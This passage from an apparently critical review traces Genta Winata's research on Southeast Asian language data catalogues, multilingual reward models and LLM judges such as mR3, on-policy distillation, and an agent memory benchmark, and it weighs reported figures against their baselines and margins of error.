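Bonus points steer contributors towards scarce types of data. In NusaCrowd, one form for a Balinese speech collection earned at least seven points, because local languages and speech both carried bonuses. The organisers halved the points for data that was scraped, machine-labelled or machine-translated without a human check. An expert reviewed each description, and two maintainers had to approve each loader.

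The results appeared that December in Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues (2022), which lists Winata as one of six main authors. Volunteers had catalogued 137 data sets in 19 languages, including 14 data sets previously closed to the public. Pooling the data helped most clearly in speech recognition. When the team trained a recogniser on each data set separately, it got 86 per cent of words wrong in Javanese and 83 per cent in Sundanese. Training on all 17 speech sets, which covered eight languages, cut these error rates to 19 and 14 per cent. A second recogniser, already trained on Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese speech, improved much less, with its Javanese error rate falling from 32 to 28 per cent.

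SEACrowd grew to 498 data set descriptions and 399 data loaders. Winata is 57th of its 61 authors and one of 22 "major contributors". Under the points system, every volunteer listed had to do a certain amount of work, but organisers also earned points for design, experiments and writing, so his credit could reflect any of these.

The catalogue covers 980 of the region's 1,308 languages, but more than 700 of those have only one or two data sets, typically word lists or unlabelled text. Only 22 have data on sentiment. Reviewers confirm that the data are available and that the licence and description are correct, but they do not relabel the examples. People had checked all the labels in 62 per cent of the data sets, and only 6 per cent came with detailed quality measures, such as how often annotators agreed.

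Maintenance is another weakness. Neither project stores the data, so ownership and licensing stay with the people who made them, but a loader can stop working when an owner moves or deletes a file. Only 38 per cent of SEACrowd's sources were originally on Hugging Face. Lovenia and colleagues say the community will keep adding and maintaining entries. But contributions stopped earning points after the deadlines in spring 2024, so later volunteers have had to work without the incentive used to build the catalogue.

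### Written, scraped and translated text

Cataloguing existing data also preserves its faults. Lovenia and colleagues traced the origin of 259 data subsets they used to test models. About 70 per cent lacked cultural relevance, many because they were machine translations from English. Another 20 per cent came from local news, social media and similar sources, and only 10 per cent came from researchers who had set out to capture local culture.

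They also trained a classifier to tell natural text from "translationese", the stiff wording typical of translations, and applied it to answers from 18 models in nine languages. It rated 59 per cent of the answers from SEA-LION, a model built for the region, as natural, against 17 per cent for GPT-4. Aya-101, which had come first on the language-understanding tasks, was last at 8 per cent. These percentages should be treated with caution because the classifier was right only 79 per cent of the time on test data. It also rated just 9 per cent of the English answers as natural, the lowest figure for any language. The models had seen more English than any other language, so the classifier was probably reacting to something besides bad translation.

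*NusaWrites* (2023) compares ways of collecting new text in Indonesia's local languages. It recommends having people write their own paragraphs, which it found the most promising method for both quality and cultural relevance. The resulting benchmark has five tasks in twelve languages, including Ambon, Bima and Rejang. The paper's finding is a reason to prefer original writing to translation, the method used for NusaX, when the aim is to capture how people write. Translation still has the advantage of giving every language the same sentences, without which the comparison between Buginese and Javanese would mean much less.

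### Pictures, and the link with Cohere For AI

Winata has since worked on benchmarks that combine language with images. He is listed seventeenth on *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?* (Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues, 2025), which describes SEA-VL, a collection of Southeast Asian images and text. He is first author on *WorldCuisines* (Winata, Hudi and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether models can answer questions in many languages about pictures of food from around the world.

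Some of these projects connect him with Cohere For AI (later renamed Cohere Labs), the research lab of the Canadian company Cohere. The lab gave SEACrowd research grants to pay for tests of Cohere's Command-R model. Two of his SEACrowd co-authors, Sebastian Ruder and Samuel Cahyawijaya, listed Cohere as an affiliation, as did at least one WorldCuisines author. Winata's affiliations on SEACrowd were Capital One and IndoNLP. He had worked with both men before their connection with Cohere, on IndoNLG in 2021, when Ruder was at DeepMind and Cahyawijaya was at HKUST.

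## Reward models and judges for many languages

Most of the data sets Winata worked on have a known answer for each question, such as whether a hotel review is positive. Many requests to a chatbot have no single right answer, so developers collect preference data, or records of which of two or more responses people judged better. They use these data to train a reward model, which scores or ranks responses and can supply the training signal for a chatbot. An LLM judge can do the same job when a developer prompts it with a question, a response and a rubric, which is the written criteria for scoring.

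A judge that is weak outside English causes problems in both training and testing. If it gives high scores to fluent but wrong answers in Javanese, training on those scores makes the chatbot produce more such answers. A developer who then tests the chatbot with the same judge will see a high score, and only someone who reads Javanese would notice the errors.

*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda et al., 2025) measured this weakness with about 2,870 preference examples covering 23 languages. Reward models did significantly worse outside English, and their preferences could change substantially from one language to another. The team included Cohere For AI researchers and Gusti Triandi Winata, who is easily confused with Genta Indra Winata because some later papers cite him as "Gusti Winata". Genta Winata is not an author of the paper. His own overview of the field is a 2024 survey of preference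 tuning across language, speech and vision, on which he is first of seven authors. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published it in 2025.

### Weighting existing metrics

*MetaMetrics* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2024) combines existing metrics to get a better automatic score for summaries, translations, answers to questions, image captions and chatbot responses. Winata is the first of five authors, four of whom contributed equally, and he did the work outside Capital One.

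Individual metrics often correlate poorly with human ratings. On a standard collection of news summaries, BLEU has an average correlation of 0.13, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. A plain average of several metrics reaches only 0.15. Metrics also have different strengths. One version of BERTScore, which compares meanings as well as exact words, measures a summary's consistency with the article well but its coherence poorly.

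MetaMetrics rescales each metric to run from 0 to 1 and computes

score = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

where each *m* is a metric's score and each *w* is its weight. A search program tries a set of weights, checks how closely the combined scores match human ratings, and uses the results so far to pick the next set. Another version replaces the sum with decision trees and drops the least useful metric after each round. On 16 November 2024 MetaMetrics stood fifth of 155 entries on RewardBench, an English test of whether a reward model picks the better of two responses.

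The method needs human ratings to set the weights, and most low-resource languages have none. It also can't detect a fault that all the combined metrics miss.

### Judging by a written rubric

A single combined number is also hard to interpret. In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that users can't tell whether a score such as 0.6543 measures helpfulness, correctness or some mixture. Winata is the last of the nine authors. Their R3 models read a task instruction, the user's input, one or two responses and a rubric, then write out their reasoning and give a score. The score can be a number from 1 to 5, a choice between two responses, or a true-or-false verdict. The team calls the models "rubric-agnostic" because users can supply a new rubric without retraining them.

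The team selected a varied set of 20,000 training examples from a pool of more than 4 million public ones. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, generated reasoning and a score for each. The team discarded about 6,000 examples that it scored incorrectly. From the remaining 14,000, they removed those that a small model answered correctly five times out of five, since training on them would add little. This left about 4,000 examples, and the team trained models on both this set and the set of 14,000.

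R3 was trained only on English data. Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), with Winata as last of four authors, tested it on Indonesian in *IndoPref*. They gave 522 Indonesian prompts to five language models, and two groups of native speakers rated the answers for relevance and fluency. Agreement between the groups was 0.97 for relevance and 0.86 for fluency, where 1 is perfect. The ratings produced 4,099 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Wiyono and colleagues describe the data set as "fully human-authored", but people supplied only the prompts and ratings, and the language models wrote the answers.

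The largest R3 model, with 14 billion parameters, picked the preferred answer in 71.9 per cent of pairs, compared with 69.8 for GPT-4.1 and 74.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Guessing would give 50. The R3 model's lead over a Skywork reward model was a quarter of a point, which is within the margin of error of more than a point either way for 4,099 pairs, though Wiyono and colleagues call it the best reward model on the test. On pairs of translations, the R3 model scored 50.4, no better than guessing.

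IndoPref also tested the judges with instructions translated into Indonesian. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost less than half a point, while GPT-4.1 fell from 69.8 to 63.5. Writing the instructions in the users' language can therefore make a judge worse. The annotators were few and came from a narrow section of the population, so IndoPref cannot represent Indonesian preferences in general.

### How the team built mR3

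*MR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025), presented at ICLR 2026, extends R3 to many languages. Winata is the last of its six authors. In many NLP papers, the last author is a senior researcher who guided the work, but this paper does not describe his role.

An mR3 model takes the same inputs as R3 and produces a long reasoning trace, a short explanation and a score. The trace matters more than the explanation. In the R3 experiments, which Anugraha and colleagues reprint, removing the reasoning from the training data cut accuracy on RewardBench from 90.2 to 82.6 per cent, while removing the explanation made no difference.

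The team began with over 3 million examples in 125 languages. They included votes by chatbot users, exam questions, maths and coding problems, and conversations labelled as safe or harmful. GPT-4.1 wrote rubrics where none existed and translated them. The teacher model, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-120B, then judged each example under three arrangements:

- instructions, rubric and reasoning all in English
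- instructions and rubric in the language of the input, with reasoning in English
- instructions, rubric and reasoning all in the language of the input

To get the model to reason in Korean, for example, the team started the reasoning with a Korean sentence and had the model continue. The technique came from a 2025 study of cross-language reasoning that Winata co-wrote.

The team kept an example only if the teacher judged it correctly under all three arrangements, so they could compare the arrangements on the same material. They also discarded examples that the smaller GPT-OSS-20B got right in all five attempts. This left 441,199 examples, which they cut to 100,000 by keeping everything from the four smaller sources and favouring the hardest exam and safety questions.

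The final set covers 72 languages, but very unevenly. Eight languages with abundant digital text account for 61 per cent of the examples, and 18 more account for another 34 per cent. By contrast, 22 languages, including Klingon, have only 34 examples between them.

The models trained on the examples from easy to hard. An example counted as harder if GPT-OSS-20B had got it right less often, and in a tie, the longer example counted as harder. The order had only a small effect, raising the 4-billion-parameter model's average over seven tests from 81.7 with shuffled data to 82.1. The choice of teacher mattered far more. With GPT-OSS-20B as the teacher, the average fell to 78.2, below the model's 79.6 before any training.

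### A small lead over the untuned model

Anugraha and colleagues report that the 14-billion-parameter mR3 averaged 85.04 per cent accuracy across four tests in which a judge chooses the better of two responses. M-RewardBench consists of translated RewardBench examples, and MM-Eval covers 18 languages. All the models in the table received English instructions, and the reasoning models also reasoned in English.

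| Model | M-RewardBench | RewardBench | MM-Eval | IndoPref | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mR3 14B | 89.18 | 90.79 | 86.05 | 74.14 | 85.04 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (the teacher) | 89.05 | 90.30 | 85.01 | 72.15 | 84.13 |
| R3 14B | 88.07 | 91.00 | 84.04 | 72.65 | 83.94 |
| Qwen3-14B, before mR3 training | 88.46 | 89.72 | 84.33 | 73.22 | 83.93 |
| Nemotron-Multilingual-49B | 89.03 | 89.62 | 76.27 | 68.40 | 80.83 |

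mR3 beats a teacher almost nine times its size by 0.91 points, which is impressive for so small a model. But most of that ability was already in Qwen3-14B, the model the team started from, and training added 1.11 points. The smallest mR3, with 4 billion parameters, gained 2.7. The lead of 4.21 points over Nemotron-Multilingual, the strongest earlier multilingual reward model, comes mostly from MM-Eval and IndoPref. On M-RewardBench, which covers the most languages, it is only 0.15.

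English and Indonesian also each count for a quarter of the mean, and two of its four tests use versions of the same examples. The team evaluated each model after every pass through the training data and reported the best result. If they chose that result by its test score, this slightly favours the models they trained.

Anugraha and colleagues attribute the gains to multilingual data. R3's results partly support this, since training on English improved its English score but left its mean score almost the same as Qwen3-14B's. However, this R3 model was trained on 4,000 examples, compared with mR3's 100,000, it had a different teacher, and its training changed only a small set of added parameters. Winata and his co-authors had criticised this sort of comparison in the paper on "scientific debt". A fairer test would be to train the same model on 100,000 English examples from the same teacher.

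Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* that reward models trained on English did 3 to 4 per cent better on average than those trained on the language being tested. Mixing languages may still help, but this result makes the missing English comparison more important.

The teacher stayed ahead on other kinds of tests. It led mR3 by about a point on regional knowledge and by less than a point on judging maths solutions. On RTP-LX, where models judge whether a response is toxic, the teacher had an F1 of 91.3 and mR3 had 90.2. This was mR3's largest gain over Qwen3-14B, which scored 78.4, and about half of mR3's training examples concerned safety. However, the older Qwen2.5-14B scored 91.3 without this training and slightly less after it.

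### Reasoning in the user's language

mR3 was still most accurate when it reasoned in English. The table shows accuracy on M-RewardBench, averaged over the test's four categories, which is why the top row differs slightly from the figures above.

| Instructions and rubric | Reasoning | Qwen3-14B | mR3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 88.4 | 89.1 |
| Language of the input | English | 87.6 | 89.2 |
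| Language of the input | Language of the input | 82.5 | 87.7 |

Training almost closed a gap of six points. This is a better argument for mR3 than the headline average, because a Korean user can check a judge's reasoning only if it is in a language they read. Anugraha and colleagues add that mR3 outperforms the untuned model when mR3 reasons in the user's language and the untuned model reasons in English. On M-RewardBench, that holds for the two smaller models but not for the largest.

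The improvement extended to languages absent from the training data. On questions about regional knowledge in Telugu, Albanian, Malayalam and Nepali, training raised Qwen3-14B's score from 49.4 to 64.4 when the model reasoned in those languages. Reasoning in English still did better, at 67.9.

The team recruited 20 native speakers of 12 languages to rate samples of the models' reasoning from 1 to 3 for factual correctness and logic. When reasoning in the speaker's language, mR3 averaged 2.78 for factual correctness and 2.67 for logic, while Qwen3-14B averaged 2.06 and 2.05. Several speakers found reasoning in their own language more fluent or detailed than mR3's English reasoning.

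Seven of the 12 languages had only one rater each, who saw 15 questions. The Telugu speaker found no improvement. The Javanese speaker's ratings rose from 1.3 to 2.0 on both measures, but mR3's English reasoning scored 2.7. The Javanese speaker also noticed that the translated rubrics often switched to Indonesian. Each of these results is one person's opinion, and these are the kinds of languages in which a developer would most need a reliable judge.

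Anugraha and colleagues suggest that biased tests may explain part of the lower accuracy outside English. That is possible where the verdict is subjective, but it is a weak explanation for maths, where the answers are known. mR3 correctly judged 92.0 per cent of solutions to Telugu maths problems when reasoning in English and 88.7 per cent when reasoning in Telugu.

### Training a chatbot on mR3's verdicts

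A judge that agrees with people on stored examples may still not train a good chatbot, so the team tested mR3 by using it to train another model, Qwen3-30B. They trained it on 78,223 pairs of responses in 69 languages with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. For comparison, they trained another copy of Qwen3-30B on Nemotron-Multilingual's verdicts.

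| Test | Before training | With Nemotron | With mR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, English only (% wins) | 49.1 | 56.2 | 57.3 |
| Chat, 23 languages (% wins) | 39.1 | 47.0 | 45.2 |
| Regional knowledge, 44 languages (% correct) | 65.0 | 66.1 | 68.8 |
| Olympiad maths, 38 languages (% correct) | 40.2 | 42.4 | 44.0 |

Nemotron's judgments produced a better chatbot than mR3's across 23 languages, by more than the margin of error. Anugraha and colleagues write on their conference slide, *Multilingual Rubric-Agnostic Reward Reasoning Models*, that mR3 yields a stronger model than other leading multilingual reward models, and they make no exception for this result.

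The chat result has its own weakness. GPT-4.1 mini judged each response by comparing it with one it had written itself. The mR3 team had set out to improve multilingual LLM judges because they did not trust them, but this result depends on one working in 23 languages. mR3's advantage is more secure on knowledge and maths questions, which have fixed answers. Native speakers would need to compare the chatbots to settle which of the two judges is better for open-ended conversation.

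### Newer judges and a different bias

Researchers now commonly use M-RewardBench to test multilingual judges. *CroCo* (2026) includes results for two newer models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, that beat the benchmark's original baselines. That comparison does not include mR3, so it doesn't show whether mR3 is better than these two models.

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) examines a bias that mR3's main tests would miss. It compares the scores that four LLM judges and four reward models, again not including mR3, give to matching responses in 23 languages. As the title says, the bias favors lower-resource languages. If a judge added a point to every Javanese response, it would still choose correctly between two Javanese responses, so its accuracy on M-RewardBench would not change. But a company that releases its chatbot only in languages where the average score passes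 some threshold would approve the Javanese version too easily.

### Learning from a teacher, and remembering a customer

Two of Winata's papers from June 2026 concern training and evaluation more generally. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OPD+*, correct an error in on-policy distillation, a method in which a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model grades every token, a word or piece of a word. Winata is fourth of six authors. (mR3 learned differently, by imitating text that its teacher had already written.)

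For each token, let *u* be the teacher's probability divided by the student's. A convex function *f* turns *u* into a penalty for disagreement. Common practice treats the resulting reward, −f(u), as fixed, although it changes as the student changes. Zhao and colleagues show that the correct weight for each token is

−f(u) + u·f′(u)

The extra term is constant and cancels out on average with the usual choice, f(u) = −log u, but not with f(u) = u log u. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, *u* is 3. The uncorrected weight is then about −3.3, which pushes the student's probability further below the teacher's, while the corrected weight is 3.

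Without the correction, training with this function and with another alternative collapsed, and accuracy on a tool-use test fell to zero. With the correction, the two functions reached 59.0 and 60.3 per cent. The usual function improved from 60.0 to 61.4 per cent on tool use and hardly at all on maths. The correction therefore matters mainly to developers who want to use a different function. The team tested only two sizes of Qwen3.

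*Momento* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can serve a returning customer. Winata is one of two senior authors. The benchmark has 161 tasks, such as making bookings and placing orders, that depend on earlier sessions. Some tasks involve dishes from WorldCuisines. To pass, an agent must leave the database in the right state, give the user a satisfactory answer and call the right tools in the right order.

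The best of five models, Gemma 4 31B, passed 78 per cent of tasks at least once in three attempts but only 48 per cent all three times. The most common error was skipping a lookup, such as checking the customer's current membership benefits. Merin and colleagues think the agents rely on what they remember from earlier sessions and assume it is still true. The skipped lookups fit that explanation, though under the strict scoring an agent also fails if it skips a lookup but still completes the task correctly. Another language model played the customer, and real customers may behave differently.
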